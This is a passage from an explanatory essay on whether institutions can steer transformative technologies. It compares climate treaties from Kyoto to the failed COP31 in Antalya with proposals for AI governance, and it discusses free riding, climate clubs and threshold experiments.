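# Can Institutions Steer Transformative Technologies? Climate Change and Other Cases Compared with AI

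## The question and the terms needed to judge it

Governments have tried to direct powerful technologies since the first factory laws. They have inspected reactors, banned weapons, subsidised solar panels and, more recently, begun to write rules for artificial intelligence (AI). Treaties, national laws and the agencies that carry them out are all institutions in the broad sense, and people have long disagreed about how much they achieve. In *Technology and International Institutions*, Rabitz (2023) describes an old debate among scholars of international relations, in which one camp held that states build international institutions to gain from cooperation and the other held that these institutions do not matter. He judges that the debate has made only marginal progress on the substance since then.

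Much of the present worry about AI draws on the history of climate change. In October 2023, as Britain prepared to host a summit on AI safety, Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, told the Guardian that countries had taken too long to coordinate on climate and that people were now living with the consequences (Milmo, 2023, *Treat risks of AI as seriously as climate crisis*). "We can't afford the same delay with AI," he said. He wanted to start with a scientific body like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reports to governments on the state of research. After that he hoped for an international research centre modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory, and perhaps one day an equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), "which actually audits these things" (OODA Loop, *AI risk must be treated as seriously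 as climate crisis*). He thought existing institutions held lessons for AI, but that no existing regulator was directly applicable to it (Slashdot, 2023, *AI Risk Must Be Treated As Seriously As Climate Crisis*).

He has since grown gloomier about cooperation. "Just look at climate", he told Axios (2025) at a summit in Paris where the United States and Britain refused to sign a joint statement on AI. The 2026 UN climate summit in Antalya ended without an overarching agreement, as Mail & Guardian's *COP31 collapses without climate deal as fossil fuel and finance divisions deepen* (2026) reported. A week later, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, warned lawmakers that AI capabilities could advance faster than anyone's ability to oversee them, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

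Hassabis claims that institutions responded to climate change too late and fears that they may do the same with AI. Neither the claim nor the fear is easy to test without first defining what institutions are supposed to do with a technology and how to tell whether they have done it.

### Three tasks, and two ways to fail

An institution steers a technology when people develop, use or share it differently than they would have without that institution. The three tasks of steering are preventing harm, promoting useful applications, and sharing the gains.

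Rabitz gives examples that fit each of them. Safety standards and liability rules, such as the Vienna Convention on Civil Liability for Nuclear Damage, serve to prevent harm or make someone pay for it. Technical mandates can promote useful applications. For example, an annex to the main treaty on pollution from ships sets standards that reduce air pollution from vessels, which creates demand for cleaner equipment. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea provides for sharing by requiring its parties to help developing countries build up their marine technology.

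The tasks can conflict. A ban on a dangerous technique also stops its harmless uses. Sharing a technology widely spreads the gains but also puts it within reach of people who would misuse it. Hassabis raised this problem with Axios about open-source AI models, which anyone may download and adapt. So whether an institution succeeded may have a different answer for each of the three tasks.

An institution can also fail by permitting too much or by blocking too much. Blocking too much is harder to see, because people who stay ill or poor without a useful product never learn that it could have helped them, while journalists can find the victims of a dangerous one. Hassabis had both errors in mind in 2026 when he called recent computer break-ins by AI agents "early warning shots" but wanted any international standards body to be nimble enough not to stifle innovation, as The Indian Express' *Google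 Deepmind's Hassabis calls AI hacks 'early warning shots'* (2026) reported.

A badly aimed rule can make both errors at once. A UCLA Law Review article, *Social Control of Technological Risks*, observes that names like "nanotechnology", "synthetic biology" and "artificial intelligence" each cover many activities with very different risks. A law that regulates by name may restrict harmless work and miss dangerous work. The article's example is cloning and stem-cell research, where scientists' incremental advances easily fell outside clumsily drafted bans.

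### What would have happened anyway

To say that an institution steered a technology is to compare what happened with a counterfactual, which is what would have happened without the treaty, law or policy being judged. Nobody can observe the counterfactual. Raustiala (2000), in *Compliance & Effectiveness in International Regulatory Cooperation*, uses it to distinguish compliance, which means that behaviour matches a rule, from effectiveness, which means that the rule causes the desired change in behaviour. People often confuse the two, but a treaty can have either without the other.

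Whaling is his clearest case of compliance without effect. For most of their history, the international whaling treaties set total catch quotas at roughly what the industry wanted to catch. Compliance looked nearly perfect, but whalers killed about as many whales as they would have without a treaty. Even the compliance was partly false, as evidence later emerged that the Soviet Union had systematically falsified its catch figures. Another example is the collapse of the Soviet economy, which reduced output and pollution and left the successor states in perfect compliance with many environmental treaties that they had done nothing to carry out.

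Empty compliance of this kind may well be common. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accept that states mostly obey the treaties they sign. They do not find this very encouraging, because states often write treaties that require little more than they would have done anyway. Raustiala's account of international law explains why. A national parliament can impose a rule on a minority that dislikes it, whereas a treaty binds only the states that consent to it, and governments that write their own obligations can set them at a level they already know they can meet.

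A rule can also change behavior when people break it. Most drivers exceed the speed limit but still drive more slowly than they would without it. Los Angeles violated American air-quality law for decades, but the number of days a year on which its ozone exceeded the legal limit fell from as many as 180 in the late 1980s to an estimated 60 or fewer in 1999. Raustiala grants that other causes may have contributed, but thinks it hard to argue that the law had no effect. Whether a target was met is therefore weak evidence of whether the rule behind it worked.

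Occasionally events provide something close to an experiment. In the 1990s Montana replaced its daytime speed limit with a requirement only to drive reasonably. Most residents drove much as before, but the share of motorists above 80 miles an hour rose from 2% to 5% in the opening months. The old limit had apparently restrained a small group of very fast drivers. The comparison is slightly unreliable, though, because most of the new speeders came from other states and the missing limit may have attracted them. The evidence on treaties is usually worse, because analysts can't observe the same world without the treaty and have to make a best guess at what would have happened.

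Raustiala counts a rule as effective if it changes behaviour in the desired direction, even if the underlying problem remains. This definition is limited for both climate and AI, because an institution can steer a technology without steering it enough to solve the problem. If harm rises smoothly, half the needed change still brings a real part of the benefit, but it may bring almost nothing if damage becomes sudden and severe beyond a threshold.

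### Ten countries and a shared benefit

Why would countries sign treaties that change so little when they would all gain from one that changed a lot? A small example with invented numbers illustrates the standard answer.

Ten countries share the same air. Each can pay 4 to clean up its own pollution, and each cleanup gives every country a benefit of 1, including the one that paid. Clean air is a public good because everyone receives the benefit, whether or not they helped pay for it. A country that acts alone loses 3, because it pays 4 and gets 1 back. If all ten act, each gains 6, because it pays 4 and receives 10.

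All ten would like to reach that second outcome. But once nine countries have cleaned up, the tenth does better by staying out. It ends with 6 if it joins them and 9 if it keeps its money, because it still breathes the cleaner air that the others paid for. Cleaning up costs a country 4 and returns it 1, so staying out is worth 3 more however many others take part. Economists call this free riding, which means enjoying a shared benefit while leaving its cost to others. If every country reasons this way, nobody cleans up and everyone ends with 0.

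Such a situation is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by not cooperating, whatever the others do, though all would gain if all cooperated. Cooperation can therefore fail even when everyone is sensible and well-meaning. Inside a country, a government can use taxes and fines to get people to cooperate. *Societal causes of, and responses to, ocean acidification* argues that some such coercion is usually necessary when the people involved are numerous, scattered and mostly strangers. No higher authority can tax or fine countries.

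In a coordination game, by contrast, each party wants to cooperate as long as enough others do, as when people choose which side of the road to drive on. *Earth stewardship*, an article on environmental policy and social norms, describes how a treaty can turn the first kind of situation into a coordination game, and cites the threat of trade restrictions in the agreement that protects the ozone layer. Suppose the ten countries do the same, and every country that cleans up withholds trade worth 1 from each country that does not. The last column of the table applies that penalty.

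| Other countries that act | Result of acting | Result of staying out | Result of staying out, with the trade penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| 9 | 6 | 9 | 0 |

Without the penalty, a country does better to stay out in every row. With it, a country does better to act if it expects four or more others to act, but still does better to stay out if it expects two or fewer. Universal inaction and universal action are now both stable, meaning that no country gains by being the only one to change course. The remaining difficulty is moving from inaction to action, which depends mostly on countries' confidence that enough others will act.

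The example makes a treaty look easier to enforce than it is, because real trade restrictions also hurt the countries that impose them. But in other ways it is too pessimistic. Real countries differ in size and exposure, and one that got 5 from its own clean-up instead of 1 would spend the 4 even if no other country acted. Countries also negotiate with each other repeatedly, so one that cheats now may lose out in a later negotiation.

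Verification is the means by which parties check that others keep an agreement, and enforcement is the penalty they impose on those who break it or stay outside it. In a coordination game, verification can do much to secure cooperation, because a country wants to join as soon as it can see that enough others have. Enforcement involves more than punishing violations, because countries need incentives to join with serious commitments, to remain, and to comply, according to *Long-Term Climate Treaties with a Refunding Club*, which draws on earlier work by Hovi and colleagues. Promises are a poor substitute for enforcement. In the mathematical model of *Combating climate change with matching-commitment agreements*, two countries each pledge to match the other's emission cuts, but if both are free to break the pledge, the only stable outcome is for emissions to stay where they were.

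### Too early to know, too late to change

The ten countries know how pollution harms them and what they would gain by cleaning it up. With a new technology, people may know neither the harms nor the benefits. Collingridge (1980), in *The social control of technology*, described the problem now called the Collingridge dilemma. A technology is easy to change while it is new, but people do not yet know its effects, which depend on uses they have not found. By the time the effects are clear, the technology is hard to change because companies have invested in it, customers have arranged their lives around it, and both will resist changes. Collingridge had little hope that better forecasting would solve this. He recommended decisions that people can reverse or correct later, so that a technology stays controllable even after it has spread.

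*Social Control of Technological Risks* tests the Collingridge dilemma against some forty years of experience and rejects its literal reading, under which control would be impossible. Regulators have done well where a new technology causes harm in a familiar way. For example, chemists already know what combustion emits and what the fumes do, even if an engine's design is new. Regulators have also done well where the danger is confined to a modest number of places under competent operators, as in civil aviation, and where it arises in research laboratories that depend on public money. Even in the successful cases, rules often arrived late and then caught up, which works only if nature does not collapse in the meantime.

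The record is worse where scientists discover a new kind of harm after the product is in wide use, where the danger depends on how people choose to use a general-purpose tool, and where the technology is hard to define. The article, which predates today's AI systems, puts AI in the last group.

Climate change does not fit Collingridge's account well. The same article points out that scientists have known the basic mechanism for more than a century, and had confirmed its potential importance two to three decades before politicians took it up. Ignorance explains some of the early delay but very little of the later delay. The delay that Hassabis warned against can therefore have two different causes: not knowing about a danger, and not wanting to pay for a benefit that others will share. His 2023 proposals mostly address the first. A scientific panel and a research centre would produce knowledge,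 and an inspectorate would provide verification. But a country that understands the pollution perfectly, and can see all nine of its neighbours cleaning up, is still 3 better off if it does not clean up its own.

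## Climate treaties from 1992 to 2026

When governments negotiated the first global climate treaty in 1992, they already had a scientific panel to advise them. The World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) founded the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) in 1988, and it published its first assessment in 1990. Hassabis would like to create a similar body for AI. The IPCC's authors are unpaid, and they review published research instead of doing new research for the panel. They state how confident they are in each finding and answer comments from outside experts and governments. Government delegates then approve the summary for policymakers line by line, by consensus.

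Delegates sometimes use that last step to water down a sentence, but a government that has approved the wording finds it harder to dispute later. The panel may describe the likely results of a policy but not recommend one, and it cannot set a country's target, inspect a power station or fine anyone. In 2018 it reported that holding warming to about 1.5°C would require carbon dioxide (CO2) emissions to fall by around 45% between 2010 and 2030, but emissions have risen since. Agreement on the science is not permanent either. Carbon Brief's *Bonn climate talks* (2026) reported that many countries at UN talks in June 2026 criticised "coordinated attacks" on science by those with fossil-fuel interests.

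### A convention without a voting rule

Nearly every country has joined the 1992 UN Framework Convention on Climate Change. Its parties agreed to prevent "dangerous" human interference with the climate, without defining the word, and to report their emissions. Rich countries agreed to aim to return their emissions to 1990 levels by 2000, but the target was not binding. The treaty also included a principle that has shaped later disputes, "common but differentiated responsibilities", which means that all countries share the problem but rich ones should do more about it.

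The parties meet each year at a Conference of the Parties, or COP. At the first, in Berlin in 1995, they could not agree on rule 42, the voting rule. They have worked under the draft rules without it ever since, so they take most decisions by consensus, according to Miljö & Utveckling's *Efter Cop31*. Under consensus, a text passes if the chair proposes it and nobody formally objects.

### Kyoto and the problem of measuring it

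In 1997, governments adopted the Kyoto Protocol, which set a binding emissions limit for each industrialised country. The limits averaged about 5% below 1990 levels over 2008 to 2012. Developing countries had no targets, on the grounds that rich countries had caused most of the warming so far and could better afford to act. A country that emitted more than its limit could buy unused permits from another country or pay for emission cuts in a poorer one. If it still missed its target, it had to make up the shortfall, plus 30%, in the next period.

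That penalty only worked on countries that stayed in the protocol. The United States signed it but never ratified it, and President George W. Bush rejected it in 2001. Canada ratified it but let its emissions climb far above its limit. In December 2011 Canada announced its exit, for which it paid no fine, and its environment minister put the cost of complying at about 14 billion Canadian dollars. Governments agreed on a second round of targets for 2013 to 2020, but too few ratified it in time, and it entered into force on the last day of that period.

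*Compliance of the Parties to the Kyoto Protocol in the First Commitment Period* (Shishlov, Morel and Bellassen, 2016) found that all 36 countries that took part to the end complied, nine of them only by buying permits or credits. But Russia, Ukraine and their neighbours had targets based on their emissions in 1990, just before their economies collapsed, so they met the targets easily and had permits left over. As Raustiala's distinction between compliance and effectiveness implies, compliance alone doesn't show how much the protocol reduced emissions. Measuring that requires an estimate of what the countries would have emitted without Kyoto.

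In *Kyoto and the Carbon Footprint of Nations*, Aichele and Felbermayr (2012) studied 40 countries between 1995 and 2007, comparing changes in emissions in those that took on Kyoto targets with changes in those that did not. Because governments already planning to cut emissions may be more likely to ratify, they used membership of the International Criminal Court as a proxy for a government's general willingness to join treaties. This assumes that joining the court does not itself affect emissions. They estimated that Kyoto cut emissions inside the committed countries by about 7%. But when they counted the emissions from everything these countries consumed, including imports, they found no reduction. The ratio of imported to domestic emissions had risen by about 14 percentage points, which suggests that some production had moved abroad along with its emissions.

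Almer and Winkler (2017), in *Analyzing the Effectiveness of International Environmental Policies*, estimated the Kyoto Protocol's effect separately for each country with an emissions target. They compared each country's emissions after the treaty with a weighted average of emissions from countries without targets, chosen to match the country's own emissions before the treaty. For the major emitters, they found very little evidence that the treaty had reduced emissions. Maamoun (2019), in *The Kyoto Protocol*, used a related method to estimate a single effect for the ratifying countries as a group, and found that their emissions were about 7% lower than they would have been without the treaty.

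These results conflict less than they seem to. Maamoun's 7% and Aichele and Felbermayr's 7% both refer to emissions within a country's borders, and neither estimate rules out that trade shifted the emissions to other countries. A 7% drop is also small compared with the normal variation in one country's emissions and the error in its twin, so it can be undetectable in a single country and still show up in an average over many. The remaining disagreement is about the comparison group. Apart from the United States and, until 2007, Australia, there were no rich democracies without targets to serve as controls. The rest of the twin has to come from developing countries, which were growing much faster for reasons unrelated to Kyoto.

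The evidence is firmer for one mechanism, the market in emission permits that the European Union (EU) set up in 2005, largely to meet its Kyoto target. *The European Union Emissions Trading System Reduced CO2 Emissions Despite Low Prices* (Bayer and Aklin, 2020) estimates that the market saved about 1.2 billion tonnes of CO2 between 2008 and 2016, or roughly 3.8% of the EU's emissions in those years. So Kyoto probably steered Europe a little. It had little effect worldwide, since China had no target and its emissions nearly tripled between 1997 and 2012.

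### Copenhagen, and the turn to self-set pledges

Governments went to Copenhagen in December 2009 to write Kyoto's successor. Rich countries wanted China and India to accept targets, but both refused binding ones. In the final hours, the leaders of the United States, China, India, Brazil and South Africa wrote a three-page accord. It set a goal of keeping warming below 2°C and promised poorer countries $100 billion a year by 2020. Each country would choose its own emissions cuts and list them. A few governments, including Bolivia, Venezuela and Sudan, objected to the text or to how the five countries had drafted it, and the conference only "took note" of the accord instead of adopting it.

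A year later, in Cancún, the parties adopted most of the same content. Bolivia objected again, and the Mexican chair ruled that one country could not veto the rest. Whether a decision passes by consensus therefore depends partly on how willing the chair is to overrule objections and on which country objects. A chair can overrule Bolivia more easily than it can overrule the EU or Saudi Arabia.

The Paris Agreement of 2015 made the Copenhagen method permanent. Its parties aim to keep warming well below 2°C and to pursue 1.5°C. Every five years each country submits a plan, called a nationally determined contribution, which is supposed to be stronger than the one before. Countries are legally required to submit plans and report on them, but not to meet their targets. An expert committee handles lapses but cannot punish them. Governments also review their collective progress every five years in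 a "global stocktake". The second will conclude at COP33 in November 2028, according to Down To Earth's *After COP31 failure, UN climate chief calls for overhaul of climate diplomacy*.

Negotiators of the Paris Agreement thus gave up enforcement to get countries to participate. Supporters hoped that regularly comparing countries would embarrass those that lagged, and that each round of pledges would make the next one easier. But Downs and colleagues would expect many governments to pledge what they meant to do anyway.

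A country can also leave the Paris Agreement with a year's notice. The United States left in 2020, rejoined in 2021, and left again in January 2026. That month President Trump ordered withdrawal from the 1992 convention and from the IPCC, a step no earlier president had taken. Leaving the convention also requires a year's notice.

### Where emissions and forecasts stand

The Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026) projects that fossil fuels and industry will release about 38.2 billion tonnes of CO2 in 2026, 0.4% less than the year before. The fall is partly accidental, because the conflict in Iran disrupted oil supplies and oil emissions fell by 1.9%. Deforestation, peat fires and other land-use change still raise total CO2 emissions from 42.8 to 43.3 billion tonnes. That total is 51% higher than in 1990, according to HeadTopics' *Emisiones globales de CO2 suben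 en 2026 pese al descenso del petróleo*.

The growth rate of CO2 emissions has changed much more than their level. Total emissions grew by 1.7% a year in the decade to 2015 and by 0.3% a year in the decade since. Solar power, wind power and electric vehicles now meet two thirds of the growth in energy demand, and half of the emissions they avoid are in China.

The world emitted greenhouse gases equivalent to 58.4 billion tonnes of CO2 in 2025, according to UNEP's latest Emissions Gap Report, cited in Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026). The annual report compares governments' pledges with what their temperature goals require. The best path back to 1.5°C that UNEP's scientists still consider possible requires a 45% cut from 2025 levels by 2035. The new national pledges would cut emissions by 11 to 15% if fully carried out.

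UNEP also projects how warm the century will get, and its estimates have moved as follows.

| Year of UNEP report | Warming if current policies continue | Warming if countries carry out their pledges |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | – | 3–3.5°C |
| 2024 | 3.1°C | 2.6–2.8°C |
| 2025 | up to 2.8°C | 2.3–2.5°C |
| 2026 | 2.8°C | 2.6°C |

Simon Stiell, who heads the UN climate secretariat, gives a bigger improvement. He said that the Paris Agreement had helped to lower projected warming from almost 5°C to 2.6°C, according to National Herald's *COP31 deadlock renews calls to reform UN climate summit decision-making*. His two numbers rest on different assumptions. "Almost 5°C" is the top of the 3.7 to 4.8°C range that the IPCC gave in 2014 for a world with no further climate policy. The 2.6°C assumes that every government meets its pledges. On current policies, projected warming is 2.8°C.

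Even if the numbers matched, it would be hard to tell what caused the improvement. Analysts in 2014 expected far more coal burning than has occurred, so part of the apparent improvement comes from an overly pessimistic forecast. Clean energy also became cheap, for reasons that began well before 2015. Changes in method can look like progress too. *UNEP Emissions Gap report 2025* (2025), from the Dutch environmental assessment agency PBL, attributes 0.1°C of that year's drop in projected warming to methodological updates. The 2026 outlook then got worse, partly because the United States had formally left Paris and partly because researchers had revised past emissions upward, a co-author of the report said in Daily Sabah's *UN warns world on course for 2.6 C warming this century*. The gap between pledges and policies narrowed in 2026, mostly because the withdrawal led UNEP to stop counting an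 American pledge that the government was not keeping.

The evidence that national climate laws reduce emissions is stronger than the evidence that the Paris Agreement does. In *Reduction in Greenhouse Gas Emissions from National Climate Legislation*, Eskander and Fankhauser (2020) studied 133 countries from 1999 to 2016 and found that each new climate law lowered emissions per unit of economic output by about 0.8% a year within three years and by about 1.8% a year after that. UNEP also cites evidence that climate policies reduce emissions in its summary for 2026, reprinted in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026). Some of those laws exist because Paris requires a plan every five years, and some would exist anyway. UNEP claims that Paris played a "key role" in lowering projected warming, according to Balkan Green Energy News' *By the end of the century, the planet will be 2.8°C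 warmer* (2025). It seems safer to say that Paris played a real but modest role, and nobody has a credible estimate of its effect in degrees.

Reducing warming by even a few tenths of a degree would be worthwhile because, according to UNEP's summary, every fraction of a degree above 1.5°C adds to the risk of irreversible change.

### Antalya, November 2026

Most years the parties close their climate conference with a "cover decision", a general political statement issued in addition to the technical decisions. They first agreed to call for a transition away from fossil fuels in Dubai in 2023, in their decision on the first global stocktake. In Belém in 2025, supporters of a detailed plan for that transition failed to get it into the formal decisions and settled for a voluntary "roadmap" outside the UN process, according to Carbon Brief's *COP30 key outcomes agreed at the UN climate talks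 in Belem*. The next conference, COP31, met in Antalya, Turkey, with Turkey and Australia sharing the presidency.

Hindustan Times' *No deal* reported that more than 130 countries at Antalya wanted to restate the Dubai wording, but Saudi Arabia and Russia resisted. Chris Bowen, the Australian minister who ran the negotiations, later told the broadcaster ABC that the Saudi position was "these words must be out" (relayed in Goodfellow (2026), *The COP We Need #7*). The final draft mentioned the Dubai decision "in its entirety" but did not name fossil fuels. It called for capturing carbon on the scale of a billion tonnes by 2035, which opponents saw as an excuse to keep drilling.

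The EU, Britain, Norway, Panama, the Marshall Islands, Vanuatu and Belize refused the draft cover decision, according to *The COP We Need #6* (Goodfellow, 2026). India, speaking for a group of developing countries, objected on different grounds. The draft attributed at least four fifths of the carbon budget for 1.5°C to historical emissions without saying whose they were, and it contained no new money. India's group was still prepared to move forward. On Sunday 22 November, two days late, the Turkish president of the conference announced that there was no consensus and that the draft had failed. The conference was the first since Copenhagen not to adopt its cover decision.

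Who was to blame depends on whose veto one counts. Chatterjee and Kung (2026) blame the EU in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, written for the Third World Network, an advocacy group that sides with developing countries. They cite unnamed sources for the claim that the EU threatened to walk out. They also dispute the figure of 130 supporters, because groups with more than 100 developing countries among them did not back a roadmap. The process has fewer than 200 countries, so some must appear in both counts. Backing the Dubai wording is also different from backing a roadmap, and a country does not always share its group's position. OPEC, the oil exporters' organisation, also defended the draft and noted that producers had been willing to accept it.

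Producers could accept the Antalya draft because the words they objected to were already gone. Oil exporters had used the consensus rule during the drafting, when the threat of an objection was enough to change the text. The EU and the island states used the same rule openly in the final session, so anyone who looks only at that session will conclude that the ambitious countries wrecked the deal.

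Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) describes many items that the parties adopted at the summit, though it calls several of them limited or procedural. They set up a technical task force on 59 indicators for measuring how well countries adapt to a warmer climate. They extended until 2029 a programme on how the energy transition affects workers, and agreed on a phased start for a related mechanism but not on what it would do. Mail & Guardian also lists a decision on the climate finance programme, whose scope remained in dispute. About 80 countries signed a voluntary pledge to get 35% of the world's final energy use from electricity by 2035.

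They adopted less on cutting emissions. The decision on the main mitigation programme failed after Saudi Arabia and Russia objected, according to *Fractured outcome at COP31 as rich nations block progress on key issues* (2026), an account by the Delhi think tank Centre for Science and Environment in Down To Earth. The account puts pledges to the Adaptation Fund, which pays for projects such as flood defences in poor countries, at about $50 million. The fund is seeking at least $1.2 billion for 2026 to 2029.

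Panama had asked for decisions by simple majority. *The COP we need* (Goodfellow, 2026) noted that on the first day of the summit the parties put on hold a proposal by Papua New Guinea and Mexico to amend the convention. Bowen pointed out to reporters that changing the consensus rule itself requires consensus, and the Arab Group considers consensus the only way forward. The reforms Stiell announced on 3 December concerned continuity between summits and left the decision rule unchanged, according to *UN climate body sets out reforms after collapse of COP31 talks* (The Straits Times, 2026).

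Majority voting does not guarantee that countries will adopt a climate rule or comply with it. The International Maritime Organization, the UN agency for shipping, can decide by vote, and in April 2025 its members approved a draft rule that would have charged ships for emissions above a limit. The United States threatened countries that supported it with tariffs, visa restrictions and port fees. In October 2025, when the rule was due for final adoption, Saudi Arabia proposed adjourning for a year, and members agreed by 57 votes to 49. Even if majority voting had put the words "fossil fuels" into the Antalya text, it could not have made Saudi Arabia pump less oil.

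### Free riding, or a fight over who loses

The usual explanation for this record is that each country does better by leaving the cost to others, as in the ten-country example. Much of the history supports it. In 1997 the US Senate voted 95 to 0 against joining any climate treaty that left out commitments from developing countries. Canada left Kyoto when it would have had to pay to comply. The near-empty Adaptation Fund also fits, because a donor gains very little from a sea wall on the other side of the world and can hope that another donor will build it.

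Aklin and Mildenberger (2020), in *Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma*, dispute the view that fear of free riders held governments back. If it had, they argue, governments would have adopted climate policies when others did and dropped them when others defected. They find little evidence of this. Governments adopted policies whether or not a treaty restrained free riders, and other countries did not abandon Kyoto when the United States did. They argue that policy depended instead on conflict within each country between those who gain from it and those who lose, such as coal miners, oil companies and the owners of energy-intensive factories, and that governments act when those who gain have more power.

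American policy since 1997 fits this well. The United States signed the Kyoto Protocol and then rejected it, and it has joined the Paris Agreement, left, rejoined and left again. These changes followed changes of party in the White House. Australia put a price on carbon in 2012 and repealed it in 2014 after the opposition won an election. France dropped a rise in fuel tax in 2018 after mass protests by motorists. Foreign governments had not suddenly begun to cheat in any of these cases.

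But the central test is weaker than it looks. Kennard and Schnakenberg (2023), in a published comment on the article, object that free riding does not require governments to react to one another. A government in the ten-country example would ignore what its neighbours do, which is what Aklin and Mildenberger observed. Their evidence counts against the idea that governments are conditional cooperators, willing to act if others do, but not against plain free riding.

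What plain free riding cannot explain is an oil exporter. A free rider wants everyone else to cut emissions, because it gets the cooler climate for nothing. Saudi Arabia wanted wording about a general move away from fossil fuels removed, and if other countries do move away from them, Saudi Arabia loses its customers. It stands to lose from success. The same goes for a coal region within a country, which suffers from a climate law even if every nation on earth passes one. (Governments that cut emissions alone are also awkward for the simple theory, though less so, because cleaner air and new industries can repay part of the cost at home.)

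Domestic opposition and free riding probably both matter, but for different decisions. People who would lose from climate policy strongly influence whether their government adopts a serious one at all, while free riding limits how much willing governments will spend on benefits that go mostly to foreigners. The two problems need different remedies, since compensating miners doesn't make a rich country pay its share into a common fund. Penalizing countries outside an agreement won't win an election in a coal district, though it may help a government defend its policy to steelmakers, because their foreign rivals would face the same cost.

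### A club with an entrance fee

The best-known proposal for such a penalty comes from William Nordhaus, the Yale economist who later won a Nobel prize for his work on climate. In *Climate Clubs* (2015), he describes a group of countries that each set a domestic carbon price at or above an agreed level and charge the same tariff on all imports from countries outside the group, regardless of the goods' carbon content. Nordhaus rejected a tariff based on carbon content because most emissions come from sources such as domestic power stations and cars, not from making traded goods, so it would put too little pressure on countries outside the group.

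He tested this in a model with 15 regions, each of which compares the cost of cutting its emissions with what it would lose in trade by staying out. With no tariff, the only stable groups were ones that cut almost nothing, as the free-riding account predicts. With a carbon price of $25 a tonne, tariffs of a few per cent brought in nearly every region. At $100 a tonne, even a 10% tariff could not sustain a broad club, because the cost of cutting emissions rises faster than the carbon price as countries run out of cheap cuts, while the loss from the tariff stays the same. Small trade penalties can therefore secure wide participation only when the required effort is moderate.

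The model also assumes that outsiders do not retaliate, which Nordhaus knew would require a change in trade law. It treats each region as a single calculating actor, leaving out domestic groups such as miners and opposition parties. Retaliation looks like the more pressing worry given the American threats over the shipping rule, because a country large enough to impose its own tariffs can use them to oppose a climate agreement as well as to support one.

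No such club exists. The nearest thing is the EU's Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism, a kind of charge that Nordhaus thought too weak. It covers steel, aluminium, cement, fertiliser, hydrogen and electricity. An importer pays the EU's carbon price on the emissions from making the goods, minus any carbon price already paid abroad. Suppose the EU price is 80 euros per tonne of CO2, and making a tonne of steel emits 2 tonnes of CO2 in a country that charges 30 euros per tonne. The full charge on that steel would be 100 euros, and it would fall to zero if the country raised its own price to 80. This gives the exporting government a reason to tax its own steelmakers, because otherwise the EU collects the money.

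Importers have had to report emissions since October 2023, and the border charge applies to goods that arrive from January 2026. But they can only start buying the certificates in February 2027, and until 2034 they will get a shrinking discount to match the free permits that European producers still receive. The effect of the full charge on emissions is therefore not yet known. Some governments already seem to be responding. China extended its carbon market to steel, cement and aluminium in 2025, and Turkey, which sells a lot of steel to Europe, passed a law that year to create its own. Both had other reasons and had been planning for years, so the border charge may have done more to speed up these decisions than to cause them.

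Developing countries' resentment of carbon border charges is easier to document. COP30 opened a three-year dialogue on trade measures, including these charges, according to SDG News (2025), and Chatterjee and Kung reported that many developing countries complained about the EU's charge by name at Antalya. They regard it as a way for rich countries to shift the cost of their climate policy onto poorer exporters. The complaint is partly fair, since the money goes to Europe and the charge is the same for a poor country's steel as for a rich one's. The EU can answer that without the charge, production would move to countries that don't charge for carbon emissions, roughly as Aichele and Felbermayr found under Kyoto.

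## Experiments on avoiding a catastrophe with an unknown threshold

Scott Barrett, an economist at Columbia University, asked whether the danger of a climate catastrophe could motivate countries to cut emissions, as a climate club would do with tariffs. If warming beyond some threshold brings sudden catastrophe, a country that cuts emissions too little endangers itself along with everyone else, so other countries don't have to punish it.

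Barrett (2013), in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, worked out when that would be enough. Suppose every country knows exactly how much the world must cut and expects the others to do their share. If one country cuts less than its share, the world falls short and that country suffers the catastrophe too. Each country will therefore do its share, as long as the catastrophe is much worse than the cost of the cuts. Climate cooperation becomes a coordination game, and a treaty only has to set each country's share.

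If nobody knows where the threshold lies, a country that contributes slightly less makes the catastrophe only slightly more likely. It keeps all the money it saves but bears only its own share of the extra risk, so the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma again.

### Ten players and 150 chips

Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, turned this theory into a game that anyone can check by hand. Ten players each start with €11 and can buy up to 20 poker chips for the group, ten at €0.10 and ten at €1.00. The cheap chips stand for ordinary emission cuts, the costly ones for removing CO2 from the air. Every chip pays €0.05 to each of the ten players, including the buyer. If the group buys fewer chips than the threshold, each player loses €15. (Players also get €20 that they can't spend on chips, so that nobody goes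 home in debt.)

Suppose everyone knows that the threshold is 150 chips, and each player buys ten cheap chips and five costly ones. Each spends €6.00, gets back €7.50 and ends with €12.50. If nobody buys anything, each ends €4.00 down. A player who bought one fewer costly chip would gain €0.95, the €1.00 she saved minus the €0.05 the chip pays her, but she would lose €15 because the group would have only 149 chips, so she buys it.

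Now suppose the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere from 100 to 200. The group can be certain of safety only if it buys all 200 chips, which would leave each player with €10.00, still far better than losing €4.00. A player who drops one costly chip again gains €0.95, but this time she raises the chance of catastrophe by only one percentage point, which costs her an expected €0.15 (a hundredth of €15). She therefore does better to drop the chip, although it was worth €2.00 to the ten players together.

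If the threshold could lie anywhere in a range of R chips, contributing one chip fewer adds €15/R to a player's expected loss. Full cooperation is stable only if 15/R is at least 0.95, so the range can be no wider than about 15.8 chips.

Barrett and Dannenberg tried five versions of a game on 500 students in Magdeburg, Germany, with ten groups playing each version. Before buying, each player proposed a target for the group and pledged an amount, neither of which was binding.

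| Threshold | Expected loss from dropping one chip | Average chips bought by a group | Players who bought at least what they pledged | Groups certain to avoid catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15.00 | 151 | 98% | 8 of 10 |
| 145–155 | €1.50 | 154 | 80% | 4 of 10 |
| 140–160 | €0.75 | 117 | 55% | 0 of 10 |
| 135–165 | €0.50 | 113 | 46% | 0 of 10 |
| 100–200 | €0.15 | 77 | 18% | 0 of 10 |

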